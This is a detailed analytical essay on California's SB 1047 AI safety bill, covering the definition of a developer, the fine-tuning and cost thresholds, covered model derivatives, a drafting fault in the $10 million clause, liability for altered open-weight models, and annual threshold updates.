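In August 2024, many people expected that the dollar thresholds, rather than the compute thresholds, would soon determine which models were covered. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, was "very confident" that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by 1 January 2027. He also presumed that 3 × 10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had noted that if the cost of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and models of that size proved dangerous, the Legislature might have to lower the $100 million figure.

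With less than a month to go, the first part of the prediction looks wrong for ordinary 16-bit training, which costs about twice the threshold or more at current prices. It was right for a while, because the B200 did far more work per hour than the H100 and, at $2.63 an hour, brought the cost down to $81 million. Demand then pushed rents up faster than the new chips had lowered the cost per operation. The prediction could still narrowly come true for a developer that trains in 8-bit precision and pays the lowest H100 price.

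The second part was much further from being true. For 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million, a B200 would have to rent for under $1.08 an hour, about a sixth of the lower December price. Even with 8-bit training, that price would have to fall by two thirds.

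## Who was a developer, and when a fine-tuner became one

Under SB 1047, a company took on duties by training a model, not by owning or selling one. Under the California Legislature's final text, the developer was whoever carried out a covered model's "initial training". That could mean training a new model past the compute and cost thresholds, or taking a covered model or derivative that already existed and fine-tuning it past the lower thresholds for fine-tuning. According to the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill placed obligations only on developers and operators of computing clusters, except that it also barred developers' contractors from retaliating against whistleblowers.

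Suppose a laboratory trains a covered model and later sells the weights outright to a software company. The laboratory remains the developer because it performed the training, so it must still review the safety protocol every year, even though it may no longer have a copy of the model. The software company controls the model but does not become a developer. If it had bought the whole laboratory instead, the duties would have stayed with the people who had the model.

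### The earlier definition and its loophole

Until June 2024, the bill treated a model's owner as a developer. In the California Legislature's text of 5 June, a developer was a person that "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model, so both the laboratory and the software company would have qualified. To narrow the definition, the text excluded third-party machine-learning operations platforms, AI infrastructure platforms, computing clusters, application developers "using sourced models", and end users.

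The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found a loophole in the exclusion of computing clusters from the definition of a developer. It asked whether OpenAI would stop being a developer if it bought a cluster and used it only to train its next ChatGPT model. The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of connected machines, so read literally, the exclusion would not have covered a company like OpenAI. But a set of machines could never have been a developer, so the exclusion only makes sense if it meant the companies that run clusters. On that reading, any laboratory with a large enough data centre could have claimed it.

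Other items on the list had similar problems. OpenAI's staff use OpenAI's models, which arguably makes the company an end user. A company that built a product on somebody else's open-weight model was an application developer using a sourced model, no matter how much further training it did. The same text had a rule meant to move responsibility to heavy fine-tuners, but this exclusion could have exempted them.

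The committee solved this by dropping the list and defining a developer by the act of training. It wanted the definition to focus on people "in the position to comply with the bill's requirements". Cluster operators kept their separate duties, so they no longer needed an exclusion. The August amendments added the cost condition and the reference to derivatives. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows the same definition in the 22 August text and the enrolled text.

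### Universities, joint ventures and contractors

Only a "person" could be a developer, a term the bill defined to include individuals, companies, partnerships and "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The definition did not require a person to be based in California. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) read the bill as covering any developer that offered its services in the state, wherever it had its headquarters.

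A public university probably fell outside the definition. The University of California is public, but its governing board, the Regents, is legally a corporation, and "corporation" is on the list. The university's best argument for being excluded would have been that the word "other" in the closing phrase implies that everything earlier in the list is nongovernmental too. Stanford could not have made that argument because it is a private university.

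This exemption was slightly awkward for a bill that also provided for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, preferably hosted by the University of California. If the university's researchers had trained a model there with 2 × 10^26 operations, nobody would have owed the duties of a developer. The risk was small, since a run of that size costs about $278 million on H100s at $2 an hour. A private company that trained a model on the same cluster would still have been a developer.

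The bill was also unclear about companies that fine-tuned a university's model. Such a company would have become a developer only if the university's model was a covered model, and the cost test for covered models depended on what "the developer" reasonably assessed. The university's model had no developer to make that assessment. A court would probably have estimated the computing cost itself rather than exempt the company for that reason, but the bill did not provide for this.

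The definition of a developer names joint ventures, so if two companies set up a venture that trains a covered model, the venture is the developer. The parent companies are not developers unless they took part in the training themselves or a court disregards the venture's separate legal status. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June version of the bill would have required courts to do so where affiliated companies had "purposely and unreasonably" structured themselves to limit liability.

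Two companies that pooled their chips without forming a venture would probably have been a group acting in concert, but the definition did not specify which of them had to write the safety protocol. It also worked badly when one partner was public. Suppose a company and a public university each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to a single run. The total is over the threshold, but the university does not count as a person, so the two are not a group of persons. The company's own share is below the threshold. The company could still have been the developer if it ran the project and the university only lent it chips.

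The same question about who "performs" training arises when a company hires someone else to do it. A car maker might design a model, supply the data and pay an engineering firm to run the training on the firm's own cluster. The engineering firm literally performs the training, but in ordinary speech the car maker could be said to do so too, just as people say a company built its headquarters when a contractor laid the bricks. Under the committee's test, the car maker is the one in a position to comply, because it will hold the weights and decide when to release the model. The bill's whistleblower section, which referred to a developer's contractors and subcontractors separately from the developer, also suggests that the car maker is the developer. Under the 5 June definition the question would hardly have arisen, since the car maker would have been a developer by owning the model.

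Some AI companies also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads data, and the company adjusts a copy of its model without handing over the weights. If a customer ordered enough fine-tuning to pass the thresholds, the company would more plausibly count as the developer than the customer would, because the company does the computing, holds the weights, and is the only one able to shut the model down.

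### From 25 percent to a fixed number

Before June 2024, the bill set no point at which responsibility passed from the original developer to a fine-tuner. It counted any modified copy of a model as a derivative and excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model. Zvi Mowshowitz considered this the bill's biggest flaw, because a company that released open weights could have been held responsible for very different models that others later trained from them. Transformer reported that Wiener, at the town hall where he announced the $100 million condition, argued that developers would not be liable once someone else had significantly fine-tuned their model, and promised to make this clear in the text.

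Under the California Legislature's text of 5 June, a model stopped being a derivative if someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. Mowshowitz, who had suggested something very similar, reasoned that below 25 percent the original developer did most of the work and should bear the consequences. He wanted the text to specify that fine-tuning included further "pre-training", meaning more of the long general training run that comes first. The definition at that point probably included this already, because it covered any training on new data after the initial training had finished.

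Fine-tuners could not calculate their percentage without knowing how much computation the original training had used. The 5 June text therefore required developers who gave others a model that could be fine-tuned to include enough information for them to tell when they had passed 25 percent. In practice, as Mowshowitz noted, this meant telling them how many operations the original training took.

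The 25 percent rule also left a gap. Passing 25 percent stopped the new model from being a derivative but did not make it a covered model. Suppose a company took a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it with another 6 × 10^25, or 30 percent of the original. If the main compute test counted only the company's own training, the new model was well below the 10^26 threshold and was not covered. Since it was not a derivative either, the original developer had no responsibility for it.

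On 20 June the Legislature replaced the ratio with a fixed number. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations now created a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning became its developer. This closed the gap and made the duty to disclose training compute unnecessary, so the committee removed that duty. The old and new rules required nearly the same amount of fine-tuning compute for a model just over the main threshold, but very different amounts for a larger one.

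| Operations used to train the original model | 5 June: more than 25 percent | 20 June: fixed number | Fixed number as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 30 percent |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 25 percent |
| 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 percent |

A company that fine-tunes a model with 5 × 10^25 operations exceeds both the ratio and the fixed threshold if the original model took 10^26 operations to train. If the original took 10^27, the company has added 5 percent to the training compute. The model then remains a derivative under the ratio, but under the fixed threshold the company becomes the developer of a new covered model.

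That result fits poorly with Mowshowitz's reasoning about who did most of the work. But the ratio had a worse problem with large models. A company could have put 2 × 10^26 operations into a model trained with 10^27 without becoming responsible for the result, even though that was twice the threshold for a covered model trained from scratch. The fixed number was also much easier to apply, since a fine-tuner had only to count its own operations. Passing it would cost about $42 million on H100s at $2 an hour, so the rule was unlikely to surprise a small business.

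The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed 3 × 10^25 but doubted that it was the right number. Until a fine-tuner reached that threshold, the original developer had to take responsibility for what fine-tuning did to the model, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". According to leaked specifications, which the committee warned might not be reliable, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. The committee also cited OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour at 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is a ratio of 65 million to one, whereas the bill shifted responsibility to the fine-tuner at a ratio of about three to one.

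The comparison shows that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour long before responsibility passes to the fine-tuner, but the change can be minor. A hundred examples might alter a model's tone or make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests, but they are unlikely to teach it much new chemistry. If a lightly fine-tuned model helps someone make a weapon, most of the knowledge probably came from the original training, which is a reason to leave the original developer responsible. The committee's worry is much stronger for a fine-tuning run of 2.9 × 10^25 operations, which could give a model substantial new abilities that the original developer had no say in.

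A July summary by the law firm Orrick (2024) still gave the fine-tuning test as 3 × 10^25 operations, with no dollar amount. An Assembly committee approved the amendments that added the $10 million condition on 15 August, by 11 votes to 3, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

The test also applied to a developer's own models. If a company had released a covered model and then used 4 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it into the next version, that version would have been a new covered model. The company would have needed to have its protocol in place before the new run and to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of using or releasing the result. An update using 10^25 operations would have produced only a derivative.

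### Where the definitions disagreed

The final text described the fine-tuning threshold in three ways, which created a harmless overlap. Under the definition of a covered model, the fine-tuning had to use a quantity "equal to or greater than" 3 × 10^25 operations. Under the definition of a developer, the quantity had to be "greater than the amount specified". A derivative was a copy fine-tuned with a quantity "not exceeding" the same number. A model fine-tuned with exactly 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore have been both a new covered model and a derivative, and the person who fine-tuned it would not have been its developer.

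The bill's definitions of a developer and a covered model also differed on the starting model, and this difference could have mattered more. A developer could be someone who fine-tuned "an existing covered model or covered model derivative", but for fine-tuned models, the definition of a covered model mentioned only those made from "a covered model". Derivatives included unmodified copies, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets a copy. On the strictest reading, a downloader would therefore always be fine-tuning a derivative and would never create a new covered model, no matter how long the training run.

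A court would almost certainly have rejected that reading. Under it, the fine-tuning threshold would have applied to almost no one but the original developers, and the word "derivative" in the definition of a developer shows that the Legislature meant to include other people. The bill also required that it be construed liberally to achieve its purposes. Still, the Legislature added derivatives to one definition in August and could have added them to the other with three words.

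### Fine-tuning by several companies in turn

Suppose an open-weight covered model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. A financial data company fine-tunes it on company accounts with 2 × 10^25 operations and publishes the new weights. A year later, a legal software company fine-tunes that version on court records with another 2 × 10^25 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, each company has spent about $28 million, well over the cost threshold. Each has used a third less compute than the compute threshold, but their combined compute exceeds it.

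The June wording did not resolve this. It defined a developer as someone who fine-tuned a covered model "using sufficient quantity of computing power". The legal software company's finished model had certainly received a sufficient quantity, so the company might have become a developer because of someone else's work.

The August amendments ruled this out by counting only a person's own fine-tuning, as Calvin explained, so neither company would have been a developer. Similarly, five unconnected companies could each have added 2 × 10^25 operations, together as much training as it takes to make a covered model from scratch, and none of them would have had any duties.

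The amendment settled who was a developer but was less clear about whether the model was still a derivative. The definition of a covered model did not mention who did the fine-tuning, so someone could still add two companies' fine-tuning runs together and call the result a new covered model with no developer. The original developer would then not be responsible for it, because it would no longer be a derivative. It makes more sense to count each company's operations separately in every definition, which leaves the model a derivative of the original. Calvin's explanation fits this reading but dealt only with the fine-tuners' obligations.

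When one company fine-tunes a model in stages, the most natural reading adds its runs together, since otherwise any company could avoid the threshold by pausing. If the legal software company adds 2 × 10^25 operations in March and the same again in September, its total is 4 × 10^25, and it would have become a developer partway through the September run. This raises the same difficulty as a first run that grows unexpectedly, because some duties apply before training begins. However, the total should include only operations on a single line of models. A company that uses 4 × 10^24 operations on each of ten separate versions of one base model has also done 4 × 10^25 in all, but no single version reaches the threshold.

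Calvin relied on the common law to stop deliberate splitting, but the bill's own definition of a person gave a firmer basis and reached further. Calvin referred to people who "intentionally evade" the threshold, but a group could act in concert without intending to evade it. If the financial data company and the legal software company had contracted to build one model together, each doing half of the fine-tuning for ordinary business reasons, they would probably have been a group, and the group would have been a developer.

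Proving that people had acted in concert would have been hard. A company that publishes its weights knows that others will train them further, and may well hope they do. That alone is not acting in concert, or nearly every release of an open-weight model would create a group with everyone who later used it. A shared plan, a payment or an agreed division of the work would be much better evidence. Volunteers who pool their computers for one large fine-tuning run plainly act together, so the group could be a developer, and the donated computing would count at cloud prices. But there may be no company to write a protocol or sign a statement.

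### Models with an unknown history

The August rule also helped people who did not know how much fine-tuning a model had received before they downloaded it. If that earlier fine-tuning had counted, a university laboratory adding 10^24 operations to a model that had already received 2.9 × 10^25 would have reached the threshold with no way of knowing it. Under the final text, the laboratory needed to count only its own operations.

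A large fine-tuner would still have needed to know whether the original model was covered, because the lower threshold applied only if it was. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations would have been a developer if the original training had passed both tests, and would probably have had no duties otherwise. Open weights would not have settled the question, because the file shows how many parameters a model has but not how many tokens its developer trained it on.

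The duty to disclose training compute would have helped a fine-tuner tell whether the original model was covered, but the committee had removed it along with the 25 percent rule. The fine-tuner could still have looked for a safety protocol, which the bill required developers of covered models to post conspicuously. A published protocol would in practice have shown that the model was covered. Its absence would have been weaker evidence that the model was not, because the original developer might have ignored the law, never offered the model in California, or been a government body with no duty to publish.

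### Heavy training of a model that was never covered

If the original model was not covered, a second company could do far more training before it had duties under the bill. The table assumes that every run of more than 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million, and that every run of more than 3 × 10^25 operations costs more than $10 million.

| Original training | Further training by a second company | Total | Is the second company a developer? |
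|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 × 10^26 (covered) | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.32 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 9.9 × 10^25 (not covered) | 9 × 10^25 | 1.89 × 10^26 | Probably not |
| 5 × 10^25 (not covered) | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | Yes, under the main test |
| 10^25 (not covered) | 3.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 | No |

The results in the top two rows are hard to defend together. The company in the second row does almost three times as much training as the one in the first, in a run that costs about $125 million at $2 per chip-hour. It also produces a model with a larger total, yet it probably has no duties. The difference comes from a gap of about 2 percent between the original models, which the second company may not be able to see.

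The finished model in the second row could still look like a covered model under the main test, because producing its weights took 1.89 × 10^26 operations. But if the main test counted operations inherited from original training, every fine-tuned copy of a covered model would also pass it, even one trained on a few thousand customer emails, and the 3 × 10^25 threshold would have no purpose. A court could avoid this by counting inherited operations only when the original model was not covered, but the text did not draw that distinction.

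In the third row, the second company does enough training on its own. An objection that the "initial training" was somebody else's earlier run would probably fail, because the definition of a developer included anyone who performed initial training "by training a model using a sufficient quantity of computing power and cost" and did not require the weights to start out random.

The 5 June text might have handled the second row better. Its 25 percent rule applied to any original model, covered or not, and a run of 9 × 10^25 operations is about 91 percent of 9.9 × 10^25. So the new model would not have been a derivative, and the second company would have been the person that "creates" it. But the new model would still have had to pass the main test, so the question of inherited operations would have remained.

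Some summaries described the fine-tuning test as if it applied to any model. Morgan Lewis described it as fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million, without mentioning that the original model had to be covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis referred in places to fine-tuning "an existing model", although the bill text attached to it said "covered model". These were probably abbreviations. A rule without that requirement would have caught the case in the second row, but also the one in the fourth, where the finished model had less than half the training a new model needed to be covered.

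A narrower rule could have separated the two. For example, the bill could have made a second company a developer if it did at least 3 × 10^25 operations itself and the finished model's total exceeded 10^26. That rule would have treated the first two rows alike and excluded the fourth. It would also have required the company to know how much training the original model had received, but in June the Legislature stopped requiring developers to share that information.

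## Covered model derivatives, and who answered for them

Most people who adapt a covered model use far too little computing power to have become developers under SB 1047. The bill treated their versions as "covered model derivatives". The company that trained the original would have had duties concerning those derivatives, even if it had never seen them.

### Four kinds of copy

The final text of SB 1047 listed four kinds of covered model derivative, starting with an unmodified copy of a covered model. A university makes such a copy when it downloads an open-weight covered model to run on its own machines, and a developer makes one whenever it loads its model onto another server to answer customers. A thief who steals the weights also has an unmodified copy.

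A copy was also a derivative if someone had changed it through "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning". For example, a company might connect the model to a web browser or switch off a filter that blocks questions about explosives. Editing the weights directly, such as by deleting a tenth of them to make the model cheaper to run, would probably have counted too, because the bill defined fine-tuning as exposing the model to additional data.

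A fine-tuned copy of a covered model counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and met a cost condition, which contained a drafting error. A typical example would be a copy that an insurer fine-tunes on 200,000 old claims letters to draft new ones.

Finally, a copy combined with other software, such as a model that a bank builds into its phone app, was a derivative. This category overlaps with the one for other modifications, since the bill's definition of a post-training modification included integrating a model into other software.

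All four kinds of derivative had to be copies of a covered model, so a small model trained from scratch on a covered model's answers was not a derivative.

### The copying loophole

Until June 2024 the bill used a similar term for nearly the opposite purpose. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), as amended on 5 June, defined a "derivative model" as a modified or unmodified copy of any AI model, or a combination of one with other software. Most of the bill's duties did not apply to derivative models, presumably to spare people who adapted somebody else's model.

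But the definition did not require someone else to have made the copy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that a developer could train a model, copy it unaltered onto different hardware, and claim the copy was exempt. This would have taken no special effort, because running a trained model normally means loading its weights onto many machines. The model that customers use is therefore nearly always a copy.

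The loophole was probably narrower than the committee feared. Some duties applied before the original training run, and copying the model afterwards could not undo them. The duties tied to release were easier to avoid this way, but they fell on the developer of the "nonderivative version", which a court could have read as whoever trained the original.

The committee closed the loophole by rewriting the duties to cover "covered models and covered model derivatives" and making the developer responsible for both. The new definition still applied regardless of who made or held a copy, so some duties now extended to copies on strangers' computers.

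### The misplaced $10 million

The final text has a fault in its clause on fine-tuned copies. That clause covered a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. The same condition appears in the definition of a new covered model, where it makes sense, because a fine-tuner was supposed to become a developer only if its run was both large and expensive. In the definition of a derivative, the condition is the wrong way round. Read literally, the two definitions classify fine-tuned copies of a covered model like this:

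| Operations used in fine-tuning | Fine-tuning cost $10 million or less | Fine-tuning cost more than $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 × 10^25 | Neither | Derivative |
| Exactly 3 × 10^25 | Neither | Both |
| More than 3 × 10^25 | Neither | New covered model |

Nearly all real fine-tuning falls in the top left cell, outside both definitions. If the insurer's letters come to 100 million tokens and the model has 500 billion parameters, fine-tuning costs about $420 on H100s at $2 per chip-hour. At the same price, $10 million buys 7.2 × 10^24 operations, and 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million. On the literal reading, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if someone had spent between $10 million and $42 million fine-tuning it.

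The other oddities in the grid hardly matter, because no real run will use exactly 3 × 10^25 operations and any larger run would cost more than $10 million at 2026 prices.

The mistake could have happened when the drafters reversed the test for a new covered model to define a derivative. A fine-tuned copy became a new covered model if it passed both the compute test and the cost test, so it should have remained a derivative if it failed either one. The drafters changed the compute condition from "equal to or greater than" to "not exceeding", but left the cost condition unchanged. If they had written "or the cost of which does not exceed" $10 million, every copy in the left-hand column would have been a derivative.

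The June wording avoided this problem. Under the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's amendments, a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations was a derivative regardless of what the fine-tuning cost. The law firm Foley (2024) described the text of 3 July in much the same way, with no dollar amount. LegiPlex shows the cost clause in the text of 22 August, so the August amendments that protected small fine-tuners presumably added it.

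A rule freeing original developers from responsibility for cheap fine-tuning would have been strange, though the Legislature conceivably intended one. Under such a rule, the developer would have answered for an unmodified copy of its model and for a copy that somebody had spent $20 million changing, but not for one that somebody had changed for $420.

The bill's supporters did not suggest that the $10 million figure released the original developer either. Calvin presented it as protection for the person doing the fine-tuning. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defined a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the August text section by section, considered fine-tuning below $10 million the original developer's responsibility.

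Law firms gave conflicting accounts of the passed bill. Pillsbury (2024) listed fine-tuned copies as derivatives with no threshold. According to Inside Global Tech, a fine-tuned derivative needed "at least" 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million, but that is the test for a new covered model. None of these summaries mentions a fault in the clause, so the only evidence of one is the wording itself.

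### Whether a court could have repaired it

The bill said it "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". That clause is the obvious basis for a court to correct the wording, but a developer facing a large fine would have objected to the court reading "exceeds" to mean its opposite.

The best answer to that objection is that the literal reading would have let a developer train a covered model, spend $420 fine-tuning a copy, and release only the copy, which would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative. A court would probably have corrected the clause because this reading would have reopened the copying loophole that the Legislature had closed only two months earlier.

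The clause on combined software could be another fix. A file of weights can't be used without a program to load it, feed it text and display the result. If that counts as combining the model with other software, almost every fine-tuned copy in use was a derivative, regardless of cost. The wording allows this reading, since the bill describes even a fine-tuned model as "a copy of a covered model".

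But this reading would also include models that were meant to be outside the definition. Suppose a company fine-tunes a covered model with 5 × 10^25 operations, for about $69 million, and puts the result in an app. The company has made a new covered model and become its developer. If the copy in the app also counts as a derivative of the original, the first developer is still responsible for it. Under the 5 June text, enough fine-tuning ended a model's derivative status even if someone had combined the model with other software. The final text had no such exception, so correcting the cost clause directly would have caused less trouble.

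Even then, a small mismatch would have remained, because only the $10 million in the definition of a covered model was to rise with inflation. Suppose inflation had raised that figure to $10.3 million, and a company fine-tuned a model with 4 × 10^25 operations for $10.2 million. The result would have been neither a new covered model, because the run cost too little, nor a derivative under the corrected clause, because the run was too large and cost too much. No such run is possible at 2026 prices.

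In many cases the fault would not have changed the outcome. The original model was still a covered model, and its developer had to consider whether it could "materially enable" a critical harm. If a released model needs only $420 of further training to give expert guidance on attacking power stations, it has arguably enabled the attack, whatever the bill called the altered copy. The developer's testing procedure also had to assess the risks of post-training modifications, which included fine-tuning of any size.

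The fault mattered more where a duty depended on the status of a particular copy. If a developer lightly fine-tuned its own model and someone stole the new version, the developer would have had to report the theft only if that version was a covered model or a derivative.

### Duties that depended on control

Some of the developer's duties applied to all derivatives, including other people's. Others applied only to derivatives "controlled by the developer".

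| Duty of the original developer | Derivatives it applied to |
|---|---|
| Plan tests of whether derivatives pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | All |
| Take reasonable care to put safeguards in place before release | All |
| Take reasonable care that people can trace a derivative's actions to it | All |
| Withhold the model if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | All |
| Assess possible harms in the annual statement of compliance | All |
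| Protect against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification | Only those it controlled |
| Be able to shut the model down | Only those it controlled |
| Put senior staff in charge of compliance by people working on the model | Only those it controlled |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Only those it controlled |

This division mostly makes sense. A developer can test before release what happens when someone fine-tunes its model, and can decide not to release it, but it cannot later guard or switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The traceability duty fits this division less well, because anyone who holds the weights may be able to remove an identifying mark. However, the developer had to ensure traceability only "to the extent reasonably possible".

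The shutdown duty had alarmed people who work with open-weight models, who feared that every copy would need a built-in off switch. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection limited the duty to derivatives the developer controlled and let the developer build the switch into the hardware instead of the model. Mowshowitz called this a special exemption for open models. He considered the inability to recall them a real danger, but one for which the bill did not make the developer responsible.

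The bill did not define "controlled". A company that fine-tunes copies for customers on its own servers plainly controls those copies. It is less clear whether a company controls a model when it licenses the weights to a cloud provider and can cancel the licence at a day's notice. Cancelling would end the provider's legal right to use the model, but the company can't turn off the provider's machines itself.

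Withdrawing an open-weight model would have raised a similar question. The developer would have owed an annual statement for as long as the covered model, or any derivative it controlled, remained in public use. Once it deleted its own copies, only other people's copies would remain, and those were derivatives outside its control. The developer could have argued that it no longer owed annual statements, even if thousands of people were still running the model.

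### The case for holding the original developer responsible

Under these rules, a developer could have had to pay for harm that somebody else did with an altered copy. The argument for this runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody should have a duty to guard against critical harm from altered copies of the largest models.
2. Small fine-tuners are badly placed to carry that duty. Most cannot afford serious safety testing, and one who means harm will ignore the law.
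3. A small amount of fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities that the original training created.
4. The original developer can foresee the usual kinds of alteration, test for them, and decide whether and how to release the model.
5. The law would ask the developer only for reasonable care, and would hold it responsible only for harms that its model caused or materially enabled.

So the original developer should answer for altered copies until someone else has done enough training to take over.

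In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, because a developer could not foresee or block every misuse. That rule is sensible for most crimes, but it works less well for mass casualties or $500 million of damage, because the culprit could never pay for the harm and the prospect of a lawsuit may not deter them. The bill also did not excuse the culprit, since its duties were in addition to those under other laws.

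The claim about small fine-tuners holds for the insurer but not for everyone below the threshold. A drug company, for example, could use 2.9 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model on its own unpublished virus research. That would cost about $40 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the company could afford a safety plan. The original developer would still have had the duties, even though it had never seen the data.

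This seems to me the weakest part of the bill's division of responsibility. The Legislature could have avoided it by using the $10 million test alone. Responsibility would then have passed to the fine-tuner at $10 million instead of $42 million, and hobbyists and university laboratories would still have been free of it.

The committee's own doubt was about whether the original developer could do what the bill asked. By its figures, a model's behaviour starts to change after only about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning. For a model with 500 billion parameters:

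6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^5) = 6 × 10^17 operations

At $2 per chip-hour, that much computing costs less than a dollar. Researchers have also repeatedly found that light fine-tuning can remove safeguards a developer trained into a model.

This is a good reason not to expect too much of the original developer, but it doesn't support a much lower threshold. If responsibility passed to the fine-tuner as soon as a model's behaviour changed, a hobbyist who had spent a dollar would need a safety protocol and an annual audit. The committee wanted the threshold to change as researchers learned how much fine-tuning it takes to make a safe model unsafe, but it did not propose going that far.

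The committee also said the developer was responsible for "guaranteeing" the safety of altered copies, which overstated the duty. The June text required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Wiener weakened the standard further in August, to reasonable care.

### Open weights and reasonable care

The objection is strongest for open-weight models. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can check the customer's data, watch how people use the result, and close an account. A company that publishes its weights can do none of this, and other people can train away its safeguards. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers might be liable for uses "over which they have no control", and that this would impede open release. Foley advised that developers licensing their models to others would need to ensure that nobody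 could retrain them to be hazardous, though this may be impossible for open weights.

The California Legislature's final text would have voided any contract that shifted liability under the bill to someone in exchange for access to the developer's products, so a developer could not have used a licence to make users responsible for their own versions. A licence could still have banned dangerous fine-tuning, and the ban might have counted as one safeguard, though not a strong one against someone planning an attack.

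The bill's supporters replied that harm done with an altered copy was not enough to make the developer liable. Suppose an attacker spends $420 fine-tuning an open-weight covered model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, then follows the model's precise instructions to shut down part of a power grid, causing $600 million of damage. The damage is large enough to be a critical harm, but whether the developer has to pay depends on several other questions.

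The bill did not count a harm if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the same information elsewhere. It also mattered whether releasing the model made a real difference. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. Calvin gave the example of someone who could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch. The original developer would not be responsible, because access to its model had not helped.

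The court would then judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care by looking at the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A developer that had never tested a fine-tuned copy would have a weak defence. It would have a much better one if it had paid experts to strip out the safeguards before release and they had found that the altered model gave attackers little help.

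The comparison with other developers could have hurt open-weight companies. Their closest rivals may keep model weights private and monitor every customer, and a court might have treated that as the standard of care. The bill made the comparison relevant but not conclusive, so an open-weight developer could have argued that its model had benefits a private one lacked.

Mowshowitz replied that the developer of an open model had nothing to fear if an attacker could have done the same harm by other means. If the attacker needed the model, and no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm, he thought the developer should not release the model in that form. He accepted that this might hold back some open models more than closed ones, but only to the extent that they were more dangerous.

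This answers the fear of automatic liability, but it does not show that developers could have released every covered model openly, and Mowshowitz did not argue that they could. The final text separately banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, however careful the developer had been. The critics were probably right that the bill would have kept the weights private for a model that light fine-tuning could turn into a serious weapon. Whether that is a fault depends on how much good the open release would do and how likely someone would be to misuse a model that nobody can withdraw.

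### After a fine-tuner took over

According to Mowshowitz, once someone had done enough fine-tuning to pass both thresholds, that person was responsible for the new model instead of the original developer. But the bill still required the original developer's safety protocol to address the possibility that people would use its model to "create another covered model" in a way that could lead to critical harm, so the developer had to consider heavy fine-tuning as well as light.

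The original developer could also have remained liable for what the new model did, because a critical harm was one that a covered model had caused or materially enabled, and the original was still a covered model. If the original model's training had supplied the dangerous knowledge and the fine-tuning had only made the model faster or more fluent, both companies might have been liable for the same attack.

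The original developer and the fine-tuner would have faced different maximum fines, because the bill set the maximum as a percentage of the cost of the computing "used to train the covered model". If the original training cost $278 million and the fine-tuning cost $42 million, the original developer could have owed up to $27.8 million for a first violation. The fine-tuner's maximum would have been $4.2 million if only its own run counted, or $32 million if the original training counted too. The smaller figure fits better with the August rule that a person became a developer only through their own fine-tuning, but the section on fines did not settle the question.

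## How the thresholds were to be updated from 2027

SB 1047 fixed the thresholds of 10^26 and 3 × 10^25 operations only until the end of 2026. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set both numbers and revised them every year. The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts of $100 million and $10 million, which would have greatly limited what it could do by changing the operation thresholds.

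### The yearly regulation

The procedure appears in section 11547.6 of the Government Code, which the California Legislature's final text would have added:

1. By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, the agency had to issue regulations updating both compute thresholds.
2. The updated definition had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards. It also had to apply to models that posed a "significant risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harms.
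3. The agency had to consider how much computing developers had used to train covered models that turned out to be reasonably likely to cause or materially enable a critical harm. It also had to consider similar federal thresholds, and input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
4. The Board of Frontier Models, a new nine-member body, had to approve the regulations before they took effect.
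5. If the agency adopted no regulation before 1 January 2027, the 2024 numbers stayed in force until it did.

The agency could change only two numbers in the definition. It could not replace the count of operations with a test of what a model can do, or exempt a large model that had proved harmless. Inside Global Tech compared this power to the Commerce Department's discretion over the federal threshold, but the federal power was wider because Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce write new technical criteria.

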